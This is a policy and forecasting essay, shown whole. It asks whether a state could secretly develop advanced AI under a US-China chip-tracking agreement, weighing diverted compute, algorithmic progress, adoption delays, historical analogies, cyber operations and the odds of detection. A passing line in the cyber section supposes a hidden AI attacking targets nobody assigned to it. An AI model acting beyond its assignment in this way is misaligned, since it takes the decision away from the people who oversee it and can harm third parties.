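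An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. The economists think each new point probably brings a bigger gain than the last, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seems to be strengthening. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

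An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to almost nothing, training still takes 50 units, so overall efficiency can at most double. AI may be better at improving software whose results are quick to check, such as code that makes a model run faster, than at inventing new designs. Progress might then be very fast for a while and slow down once the easier improvements ran out.

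Many estimates of explosive growth also include economic feedback, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy with fully automated software research and 5% automation in other research sectors, and growth became explosive within six years. A covert project could not openly sell its products, so it would have to rely mostly on improvements to its own software and on government funding.

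Forecasters have answered different questions. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, how likely it was that effective compute, which combines the growth of chips and of software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts gave a median estimate of 20%, and the superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. That could happen without any acceleration, since an AI might build its successor no faster than people would have.

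AI companies hold most of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues would like to know how much the companies spend on staff, experiments and AI agents, and how much training compute they use. The clearest test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, but that would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to disclose their progress in automating research, and Anthropic plans to keep publishing its index. A state running a covert project would publish nothing, so its rivals would have to estimate its rate of progress from what these companies reported about their own.

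## How far a hidden project could get with little computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic use some of the world's largest stocks of AI chips to automate their research. A covert project would have only the chips that its government could keep out of the count made under an agreement. The most detailed estimate of how many chips that might be is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and a small group of forecasters published in July 2026.

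The scenario describes "Plan A", a deal in which the United States and China trace nearly all the world's AI chips, move them to data centres that both countries can inspect, and let AI advance at an agreed pace. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. It assumes that the US carries out the plan competently and that China cheats if cheating looks worthwhile.

### How many chips a cheater could keep

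The AI Futures Project estimates that a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. It puts the probability that the true figure falls in this range at 80%. Its median estimate was about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before accounting for the chance that the US detects the project.

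One branch of the scenario follows a covert project with only about 500,000 H100e. In a reply to a reader, one author compared this with about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, about half of it used for AI research and development. The hidden stock would then be 0.25% of the world total. The diversion range and the median come from a supplement on covert projects, which readers quoted in online discussion. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that more work could improve the analysis considerably.

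Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, uses a figure near the top of the range. He writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5%, or 3 million H100e out of 200 million. He reports that the AI Futures Project calculates a country training dangerous military AI on this compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

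Half a million H100e is a small share of the scenario's total but a lot of compute by recent standards. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The hidden project would have nearly a fifth of that.

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated that an American national project could have about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027 and use them for a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations. At the same rate per chip, a hidden project with 500,000 H100e could perform about 4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, roughly nine times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 3, the largest known training run as of July 2025. But the open national project would have 54 times as many chips, for about the share of national income that the US spent on the Apollo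 programme at its peak.

### What a 200-fold disadvantage does to research

The scenario's covert project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips, while researchers elsewhere have about 100 million, or 200 times as many. In the economists' growth model, research speed depends on compute raised to the power λ, so if both sides start with the same software, the hidden project begins 200^λ times slower. That is 200 times slower if λ is 1, and about 14 times slower if λ is 0.5.

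The table applies the same calculation to other estimates of the hidden stock, all measured against 100 million H100e of open research.

| Hidden stock | Share of 200 million H100e | Times slower if λ = 1 | Times slower if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 22 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 200 | 14 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 67 | 8 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 36 | 6 |

A low λ helps the cheater. When λ is low, most of the rival's extra chips are used for overlapping work, so having few chips is less of a disadvantage.

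The ratio of 1 to 200 may exaggerate the gap, because it compares one project with all the world's laboratories combined, and laboratories that keep secrets from each other duplicate work. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling American compute under one organisation would multiply the largest project's share by four or five. If the same held in 2029, the leading company would have 20 to 25 million H100e for research. The hidden project would at first progress 40 to 50 times slower than that company if λ is 1, and 6 or 7 times slower if λ is 0.5.

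Readers of the scenario doubted its timetable. The full pause takes effect in early 2030, and without a deal superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 or 2031. One reader worked out that the covert project in one branch does not reach superintelligence until about 2044, and asked why one year's work should take more than ten years. An author replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project would have very little of it.

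With λ at 0.5, the simple model gives almost the same answer, since one year of open research would take a hidden project about 14 years. The match is partly coincidence, because the AI Futures Project's model includes other effects. With λ at 1, the same research would take 200 years.

The project could also try to speed up its own research, but it would start very slowly. If open research, done entirely by AI, doubles the efficiency of AI software in three months, a hidden project with 500,000 H100e and λ at 0.5 needs about 3.5 years for its first doubling. If the returns to software research, r, are 1.2, the hidden project needs about 27 years for ten doublings, while the open researchers need about two years. Even if r is 3.6, the top of the range that Davidson and Houlden used, the hidden project needs almost 15 years.

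### Why the cheater would not be working alone

These calculations compare the hidden project with unrestricted research, but an agreement would also restrict its rivals. If λ is 0.5, a project with 500,000 H100e moves at one fourteenth of the unrestricted speed. Honest countries would stay ahead if the agreement let legal research advance at a tenth of the unrestricted speed, but the cheater would overtake them if the limit were a twentieth. If the agreement froze AI completely, any progress by the cheater would put it ahead.

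Plan A avoids a permanent freeze partly for this reason. The two governments raise the permitted level of AI together during the early 2030s, then pause at about the level of the best human experts. By the reader's estimate, the covert project reaches that level around 2043, several years after the legal laboratories. It gains an advantage only if it then goes further while the pause is still in force, and Plan A aims to end the pause by 2040.

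A trained AI system is a file that a government can copy, so a hidden project could also start from a system trained before the deal, without repeating the huge training run. It could spend its chips on running and improving that system. The reader who questioned the timetable doubted that China would accept a pause that kept it a year behind the US. A deal that let China catch up would also give a Chinese covert project a stronger starting model.

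Another reader objected that even a small share of the world's chips might be enough for a hidden project. He estimated that a human brain performs about as many calculations as one H100e, or perhaps only a quarter as many, so 500,000 H100e could run the equivalent of 500,000 to 2 million brains. The number of calculations a brain performs is very uncertain, and nobody has built AI software that uses chips as efficiently as a brain uses its neurons. If a hidden project had such software, it would have the equivalent of a large research staff working around the clock.

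A covert project's most important help may come from other people's research. Plan A requires laboratories to publish their algorithms so that each government can see what the other's laboratories are doing. A covert project could read the same publications and get the results of experiments run on 100 million H100e without needing the chips.

How much better algorithms would help a hidden project depends on whether they work at a small scale. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the innovations it tested saved the same modest proportion of compute at any scale, and that together these gave less than a tenfold improvement in pretraining efficiency. Most of the efficiency gained over the past decade came from innovations that save more as training runs get larger, so a project with few chips would benefit less from them.

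But a project with 500,000 H100e could do larger training runs than anyone had done by mid-2025. It would so get the full benefit of any method that already worked well at that scale, and miss only the extra savings that appear in larger runs.

### How quickly hidden chips gain value

Algorithmic progress gradually makes up for a shortage of chips. If new methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, 500,000 H100e can do the work of 1.5 million after one year and 4.5 million after two. At that rate, a hidden project would take just under five years to close the 200-fold compute gap with the open research done in the deal's first year.

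Several estimates put the rate at about this level. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that range from just under three times a year to about four. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a wider range, from several times a year to ten or more, and says that changing some statistical assumptions could shift an estimate almost tenfold. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress may come from better training data. A hidden project cannot always copy data as easily as a method from a paper.

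The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The older threefold estimate focuses on pretraining between 2012 and 2023, whereas MIRI's includes the later stages of training, where developers have recently made much progress.

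A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought 16- to 26-fold was a reasonable or slightly high estimate of how much the computing power needed to reach a given test score falls each year. He thought this rate overstated real progress, partly because developers of recent models may have tuned them to the tests or trained them on data containing the answers.

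The table shows how long a 200-fold gain would take with 500,000 H100e at each rate. The row for 1.5 is an invented example of an agreement that greatly slows algorithmic progress.

| Efficiency gain per year | Where the rate comes from | Years to gain 200-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Invented example | 13 |
| 3 times | Earlier research on pretraining | 4.8 |
| 3.5 times | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 4.2 |
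| 10 times | Upper figure from Epoch AI | 2.3 |
| 16 times | Lower figure from MIRI | 1.9 |
| 60 times | Upper figure from MIRI | 1.3 |

The hidden chips would need more than ten years only if efficiency grew by less than about 1.7 times a year, and every measured rate in the table is higher. The AI Futures Project's long timetable therefore depends heavily on the agreement slowing algorithmic progress, or on much of that progress being useless to a small project.

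MIRI's figures are the least suitable for predicting how a cheater would do beyond the agreed limit. They measure how little computing power developers need to match what another developer has already achieved, and catching up is easier when there is a stronger model to learn from. A covert project could catch up with the best legal model this way. To go further, it would have to find improvements itself, using its few chips.

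The hidden chips would also wear out. One reader of *AI 2040* understood that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, and Berg and Ho assume a four-year life when they estimate the value of American hardware. If half the hidden chips failed every five years and the project could not replace them, the 200-fold gain would take about 20 years instead of 13 with algorithms that become 1.5 times as efficient each year. With algorithms that become three times as efficient each year, it would take 5.5 years instead of 4.8, so wear matters much less when algorithms improve quickly.

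*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives the strongest grounds for thinking that a project with a fixed number of chips would stall. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons and training compute have both grown steadily since 2019. In the paper's model, investing in compute also produces algorithmic progress, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. If OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, systems that can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than the existing trend suggests.

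The model implies that a hidden project with no new chips and no outside help would stop making progress. But it assumes that software can't keep improving itself without more compute, so it cannot show that such improvement is impossible. Its experimental support is also limited, as the paper acknowledges. The experiments compare language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

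Forethought takes the opposite view in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* It accepts that a fixed amount of compute limits how many experiments can run at once, and that training each new generation of AI can take months. But better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need. If that compute keeps falling, by a factor of three each year, an experiment that needs 900 chips today will need 100 in two years, and a project with the same chips could run nine times as many.

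### Whether to limit chips or algorithms

The designers of an agreement can influence how quickly hidden chips become more useful. The AI Futures Project wants legal laboratories to improve their AI mainly by using more compute, because algorithms leak to covert projects and chips do not. A new model design or training formula can spread in a single paper. Large collections of training exercises, and methods that depend on particular hardware or a very large scale, are harder to pass on, so the AI Futures Project wants regulators to steer companies towards these.

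Publishing every discovery should also reduce the profit from making one, so companies would have less reason to look for them. A podcaster who interviewed one of the authors says he conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

Another reader thought regulation could slow algorithmic progress by no more than half. He imagined an Indian company publishing a modest improvement that also turns out to make its models smarter. By the time officials notice and raise it with other governments, companies elsewhere have copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it.

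Halving the speed of efficiency growth would still help. If efficiency would otherwise triple every year, it would grow by about 1.7 times a year instead, and a 200-fold gain on the hidden chips would take almost ten years, close to the AI Futures Project's timetable. If efficiency would otherwise grow 16-fold a year, it would grow fourfold at half the speed, and the same gain would take less than four years.

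Some critics of Plan A would restrict the supply of chips instead. One thought heavy restrictions on compute might be enough on their own to gain 15 to 30 years, since algorithmic progress would also slow without large experiments. Another proposed destroying chip factories and many existing chips, which he considered much easier to check than rules about algorithms.

An agreement that cuts the world's supply of chips makes a hidden stock a larger share of the total. A project with 100,000 H100e has one chip for every 2,000 when the world has 200 million, and one for every 50 if an agreement cuts that to 5 million. One AI Futures author thought such a project would gain little under Plan A but might matter if the legal AI industry had shut down. He imagined a shutdown lasting until 2040 while a hidden project improved its algorithms 10- to 100-fold over ten years, or about 1.3 to 1.6 times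 a year. By then the project might be only a few years from fully automating AI research.

Tom Davidson of Forethought has a different objection to Plan A. He worries that if the agreement collapsed, the large legal stock of chips would become "dry tinder" that governments could quickly turn to unrestricted research. A covert project might then matter mainly for the algorithms it had developed. If its government seized even 20 million supervised H100e, it could run those algorithms on 40 times as much computing power as it had hidden.

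### Why the date of the agreement matters

The longer governments wait, the less a hidden project has left to discover. The table shows how long the project would need to finish the remaining work alone, with λ at 0.5 and no acceleration or published research to help it.

| Time unrestricted research still needs when the deal begins | Hidden project with 500,000 H100e | Hidden project with 1.5 million H100e |
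|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 71 years | 41 years |
| 2 years | 28 years | 16 years |
| 1 year | 14 years | 8 years |
| 3 months | 3.5 years | 2 years |

An agreement that begins with five years of work remaining leaves a wide margin for error about the size of the hidden stock. With three months remaining, the margin is only a few years, and published algorithms could shorten it further. One of the AI Futures authors similarly thought covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI could do all the coding in AI research. Plan A begins about a year before that point, and he would prefer to start even earlier.

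The number of chips a cheater could divert also grows over time. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 20 million H100e from the leading chip designers so far. A quarter of 1% of that is 50,000 H100e, which could repeat the Grok 3 training run in about 108 days. At the recent growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year, the world's stock would reach 200 million in about two years, and the same share would be 500,000. Chips are easier to track if governments count them from the day they leave the factory than if companies have already resold or moved them.

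But an early agreement would have to last longer. Alexander notes that the START treaties lasted a few decades but expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He also expects that better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns. Anyone could then hide enough compute, and no agreement of this sort would work. He thinks governments have a few decades at most before that happens.

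Politics also favors a later start. The AI Futures author who wanted an early start expected governments to become more willing to act as AI's effects grew, but feared that by then it might be too late. If a government waits until the danger is obvious, its rival's hidden project may already have an AI system that can do much of the remaining research.

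## Whether a secret lead in AI can be turned into power over rivals

Suppose a hidden project overcomes its shortage of chips and builds an AI system far ahead of its rivals' systems. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, its government still has to use the system to change something outside the project, such as the strength of its armed forces, the size of its economy or the effectiveness of its rivals' defences. Some writers expect this step to take years or decades. Others think a sufficiently capable AI would carry out most of it itself.

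### Why inventing a technology is not enough

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI's effects will come slowly. They expect AI to change economies as much as electricity did, but over decades, because inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it each take time. In an example from Narayanan's slides of the same title, a language model is a method, and an AI code editor is a product based on it. Early adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Institutions adapt last, which may require new laws or a different organisation of work.

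People can be slow to use even a product they already have. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology points out that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason for longer before answering, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks of the delay.

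Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. They don't think it would produce superintelligence, because an AI that redesigns itself would still face external obstacles. If they're right, a secret project could build a very capable system and gain little from it.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues that states rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, and that inventing it first matters much less. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States became the leading economy by training large numbers of mechanical engineers and spreading machine tools across many industries. In the 1980s Japan overtook the United States in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy.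 It never did, which Ding attributes to wider use of computers in the United States.

A covert project has the opposite strengths, since it concentrates on invention and keeps the result from nearly everyone who could use it. But Ding's cases are about economic leadership over decades, and none of the technologies in them could help with its own adoption. The cases are therefore much weaker evidence about what a state could do to a rival in a few months.

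### How much of AI's work reaches users

AI has advanced furthest in software, so the delay should be smallest there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

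| What the researchers counted | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the people who still review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means one is a poor replacement for the other. At that elasticity, if the two count equally towards a finished product, doubling AI's contribution raises output by 21%, and making it unlimited raises it by only 26%.

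The comparison was not randomised, and developers may adopt a tool just when they have more work to do. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They could not see most software that companies write for their own use, and they warn that the figures may not apply to other fields.

Getting people to use new software was even harder than releasing it. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. A government with a secret AI would have less trouble getting its results used, since it could order its staff to use them. It would still need people to check the work, and secrecy limits how many it can ask.

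### Armed forces may adopt AI faster

Narayanan and Kapoor treat military AI as a special case that needs deeper analysis. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, explains why the delay may be shorter in the military. He points out that a hospital risks lawsuits if a new tool fails, while most of the consequences of a military failure fall on taxpayers and people on the battlefield. Armies also fear falling behind an enemy. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each instead of choosing one, and it tells staff in its strategy that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

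Israel's armed forces went from identifying about 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day with the help of AI. That shows how quickly an army can adopt a tool, but it is weak evidence of how well the tool works. Sullivan calls the systems' real performance unknown and hotly debated.

Former officials were less sure that armed forces would adapt quickly. For OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed national security experts, who often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared an army that can't absorb AI to a person with a wired jaw at a feast. OpenAI sells AI to governments, so it has an interest in urging them to adopt it sooner, but Danzig's point does not depend on that.

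### What a cheater cannot do in secret

Armed forces routinely classify the details of their weapons, but a covert project has to hide that the system exists, which is much more restrictive. The Pentagon has given advanced AI tools to millions of people, and no government could do that with an AI it denied having. The Soviet biological weapons programme had to mislead most of its own staff about the purpose of their work.

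Different uses of a hidden AI would expose it to very different degrees.

| Use of the hidden AI | What it needs outside the data centre | What outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms | Factories, parts, operators, exercises | Construction, purchases, flights |
| Missile defence | Radars and thousands of interceptors | Flight tests and launch sites |
| Finding submarines | Sensors across large areas of ocean | Ships laying them, trials at sea |
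| A faster-growing economy | Robots, power plants, millions of users | Output and trade |
| Planning and intelligence analysis | A few trusted officials | Very little |
| Breaking into computers | Network access and a small team | Little until someone finds the intrusion |

A new weapon illustrates the first three rows. Suppose it normally takes 12 years, with four for design, three for tests and five for production. If AI cuts the design work to a tenth, the weapon takes 8.4 years, but the eight years of tests and production are as visible as before. If AI also halves those two stages, the weapon takes 4.4 years, and rival governments can watch for four of them. In both cases, AI removes 3.6 of the four years that the government could have kept secret anyway.

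Pruet and colleagues describe a more alarming case, in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at its earlier pace, and missile submarines might become easy to find. Pruet and colleagues also think discoveries made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to observe, so researchers could do some of this work in secret. But someone would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea before they could locate a submarine.

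The government could build openly and claim that ordinary research had produced the designs. It could most easily give a civilian reason for building robots or power plants, which every country wants. This cover would protect the secret for a while, though a run of unexplained successes would raise suspicion.

It could also wait until the AI had designed everything and then build as fast as possible in the open. How long that would take depends on how quickly factories and robots can produce more of themselves. The economist Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), guesses that physical capital might double about once a year after AI can do all human work. At that rate, a state that started with AI-run factories equal to 1% of its rival's industry would need nearly seven years to match it, even if the rival built nothing more. If capital doubled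 every month, catching up would take about seven months.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to August 1949, which makes those years the closest historical test of whether a large technological lead gives a state control over a rival. American factories also made roughly half of the world's industrial goods just after the war, so few states have ever had a larger lead.

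The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not give Washington control over the Soviet Union. In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. Moscow refused and continued its own bomb project. American influence grew most among countries that wanted it, such as the Western European states that received American aid.

One reason was that the United States had not turned its invention into a usable force. When David Lilienthal, the head of the new Atomic Energy Commission, reported on the arsenal to President Truman in April 1947, none of the bombs was assembled. Assembling one took about 39 men more than two days. In 1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry atomic bombs, and the B-29s that Truman sent to Britain during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin could not.

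The bombs might not have won a war quickly either. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% and kill as many as 2.7 million people, but concluded that this alone would not force a surrender. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have advanced into Western Europe, so Moscow could have retaliated without atomic bombs.

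Washington was also unwilling to do what control would have required. Some Americans proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but Truman never adopted the idea. The monopoly may have prevented some Soviet actions, such as an attack on the aircraft supplying Berlin, but nobody can observe what didn't happen. The years from 1945 to 1949 are therefore good evidence that a leader may not use its advantage, but weaker evidence that it could not.

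The comparison with AI is imperfect, and the differences do not all favour the same side. Using an atomic bomb meant killing great numbers of people. Leaders might be more willing to use an AI system to steal secrets, disrupt a weapons programme or shut down a network. Developers can also run as many copies of an AI system as their chips allow, while each early bomb needed scarce plutonium or uranium. Truman's restraint is a poor guide to how a government that has already broken an agreement would act.

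On the other hand, a rival today would probably have nuclear weapons, unlike the Soviet Union when the United States first had the bomb. A cheater would risk retaliation against its own cities, whereas the United States mainly risked losing Western Europe. The cheater would also have to keep its advantage secret. Truman announced the bomb publicly, and the announcement helped him even when the United States had very few bombs.

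### Cyber operations as the exception

Attacks on computers avoid many of these limits. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI, told Rodriguez in an interview that he expects armed forces to adopt AI fastest in cyber operations. AI already operates on computer networks, whereas an army on the ground depends on logistics. A hidden project could use its own machines to develop an attack and then deliver it over the internet, without a test that satellites could photograph.

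AI is improving quickly in this area. Pruet and colleagues cite this as an example of "spiky AI", meaning AI with extraordinary abilities in a narrow field. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for these skills.

Even a fairly unreliable attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. If an AI system broke into a network in 30% of its attempts, and each attempt were independent, it would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries. In practice, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make later ones harder. A hidden AI might also expose the project that built it by attacking targets nobody had assigned to it.

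Breaking into a network also falls far short of dominating a nuclear power. Analysts estimate that the Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching. On the morning of its invasion in February 2022, Russia disrupted a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used, but Ukraine kept fighting.

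Both attacks came from human teams, and a much more capable AI might attack thousands of targets at once. But an attacker can remove a rival's ability to retaliate only if nearly every part of the attack works. Suppose a government must disable ten separate systems, such as the communications of each missile force. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 35%. At 99% each, it is 90%. The attacker can't rehearse against the real systems without risking discovery, so it may not know whether its chance of disabling each one is closer to 90% or 99%. Some systems may also not be connected to any network it can reach.

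A cyber lead could still be very useful without bringing dominance. A cheater might read its rivals' messages, steal their AI methods to help its own project, or quietly slow down their research. It would lose part of this advantage if it attacked openly, because victims can repair a weakness once they know about it.

Using AI for planning needs even less deployment. The government would need only a few officials who trusted the AI's advice, though they would have little experience on which to base that trust. Pruet and colleagues discuss how many decisions ahead a side can reliably foresee the consequences of a move. If one side can see eight decisions ahead and its rival only six, it can offer a deal or leave a supply route exposed in a way that turns out badly for the rival only at the seventh. They think small improvements could suddenly open up such options.

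### Whether AI could shorten the delay

The case for delay depends on people still doing most of the integration. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI systems that work like remote employees, which an office could take on without redesigning its procedures. Such systems could write the connecting software, check one another's work and train the human staff. If a government trusted them to do this, the delay might be much shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

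The software study offers limited support so far. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, and all three generations of tools raised them by 30%, so better AI did lead to more finished work. But the increase in commits grew faster, from 40% with autocomplete to 180% with all three, and the human stages held back a larger share of what AI produced.

Physical work has its own limits. A better robot controller can spread overnight, but building the robot requires a factory, which needs power and machine parts. AI might design simpler factories and direct unskilled workers through each task. But some delays come from other people's decisions, such as a foreign supplier's refusal to sell. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for these delays than for office work, where an authoritarian government could order its staff to rely on the AI.

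### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

Davidson looks at how a country might dominate its rivals without attacking them. Countries now grow at roughly steady percentage rates, so two economies growing equally fast keep the same relative size. He argues that once AI can do all mental and physical work, a country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. Growth might then speed up as an economy got larger. He calls the argument tentative and notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

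In his simplest model, a country's output at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its starting output and k sets the pace. An economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. In the following example, a leader starts with 60% of world output and grows at 3.3% a year, while everyone else forms a single bloc that starts at 2.2%.

| Year | Leader's output | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
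|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 15 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 24 | 300 | 86 | 78% |
| 27 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 29 | 1,800 | 113 | 94% |

The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 30, so it must stop being accurate before then. Most of the divergence comes in the last few years. If both growth rates started ten times higher, the whole process would take three years instead of thirty.

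The leader needs more than half of world output at the start. The United States has about a quarter, and if the rest of the world traded freely among itself, it would outgrow the United States. Davidson thinks AI could lift the American share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The Trump administration makes the same comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (White House, 2026), which describes how industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. Davidson adds that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

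A leader must also be willing to give up some trade, since no country makes everything it needs. In Davidson's example, a sudden break in trade might cut every economy's output to a third for a while, but the leader's share of total output would not change. If growth were fast enough, the leader would recover quickly, and threatening to cut off trade might be enough to win it favourable terms.

Davidson considers copying the most convincing objection to the idea that a leader in AI could outgrow the rest of the world. Others can imitate each technology that the leader has to discover. China's DeepSeek built a reasoning model by building on American companies' methods, and even a graph in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model helped others reproduce it. Other countries can also buy a robot and take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American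 AI would probably earn the most by helping foreign firms build things abroad. Stopping this would take a large and unpopular government effort. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world if it made that effort, but that it is unclear whether it would.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought leaks would nearly stop once AI did the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the staff. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo.

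A covert project would begin with some of that protection against copying but would lack nearly everything else. A state can't hide half of the world's output, and it can't withdraw from trade without other countries asking why. While its AI stays hidden, its economy grows no faster, so the process Davidson describes would start only after the government revealed the AI. His argument also deliberately leaves out military intervention by other countries. A small cheater in particular would depend on its trading partners to keep supplying it.

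In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) modelled how fast such an economic lead would grow. The leader and follower in his model differ in the quality of their AI, its use in the economy and their computing hardware. Each gap can widen the others, because better AI gets wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and higher income pays for more hardware. He ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions, and in about half of the runs the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

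That share is not a probability, because Sytsma drew his assumptions evenly from wide ranges. More than 60% of the range for the feedback of AI quality on itself was positive, meaning that a lead in AI quality tends to widen on its own. Positive feedback was present in 96% of the runs that reached the 100-fold gap, so the result depends largely on a disputed assumption. He also assumed that AI can replace human labour completely and that it works reliably.

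The timing is more useful for judging a covert project. Even with self-reinforcing AI progress, the leader took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap. A longer head start helped less than one might expect. When investment responded quickly, a three-month head start led to a 100-fold gap in 46% of runs, and a two-year head start in 62%.

In the other 4% of cases, the gap came almost entirely from reinvesting income in hardware, and it took longer to open. A project could not do this while hidden, because it would have no products to sell and could not expand its data centres unnoticed. Its AI might keep improving in secret, but its income could only begin to outgrow its rivals' once its government let people use the AI.

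## Whether the other side would find out in time and could respond

A government gains little from a covert AI project until it can use the AI, and rivals can look for the project that whole time. A reward that takes longer to arrive is therefore worth less. If rivals have a 20% chance of discovering the work each year, a two-year project has a 64% chance of staying hidden until it is finished, and a 12-year project has a 7% chance.

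### How the length of the project changes the odds

Nobody has measured the yearly chance that a hidden AI project would be discovered, so the table below uses a range of values. A project short of chips might take anywhere from under two years to more than ten, depending mainly on how fast algorithms improve.

| Chance of discovery each year | Hidden after 2 years | Hidden after 5 years | Hidden after 12 years |
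|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 54% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 28% |
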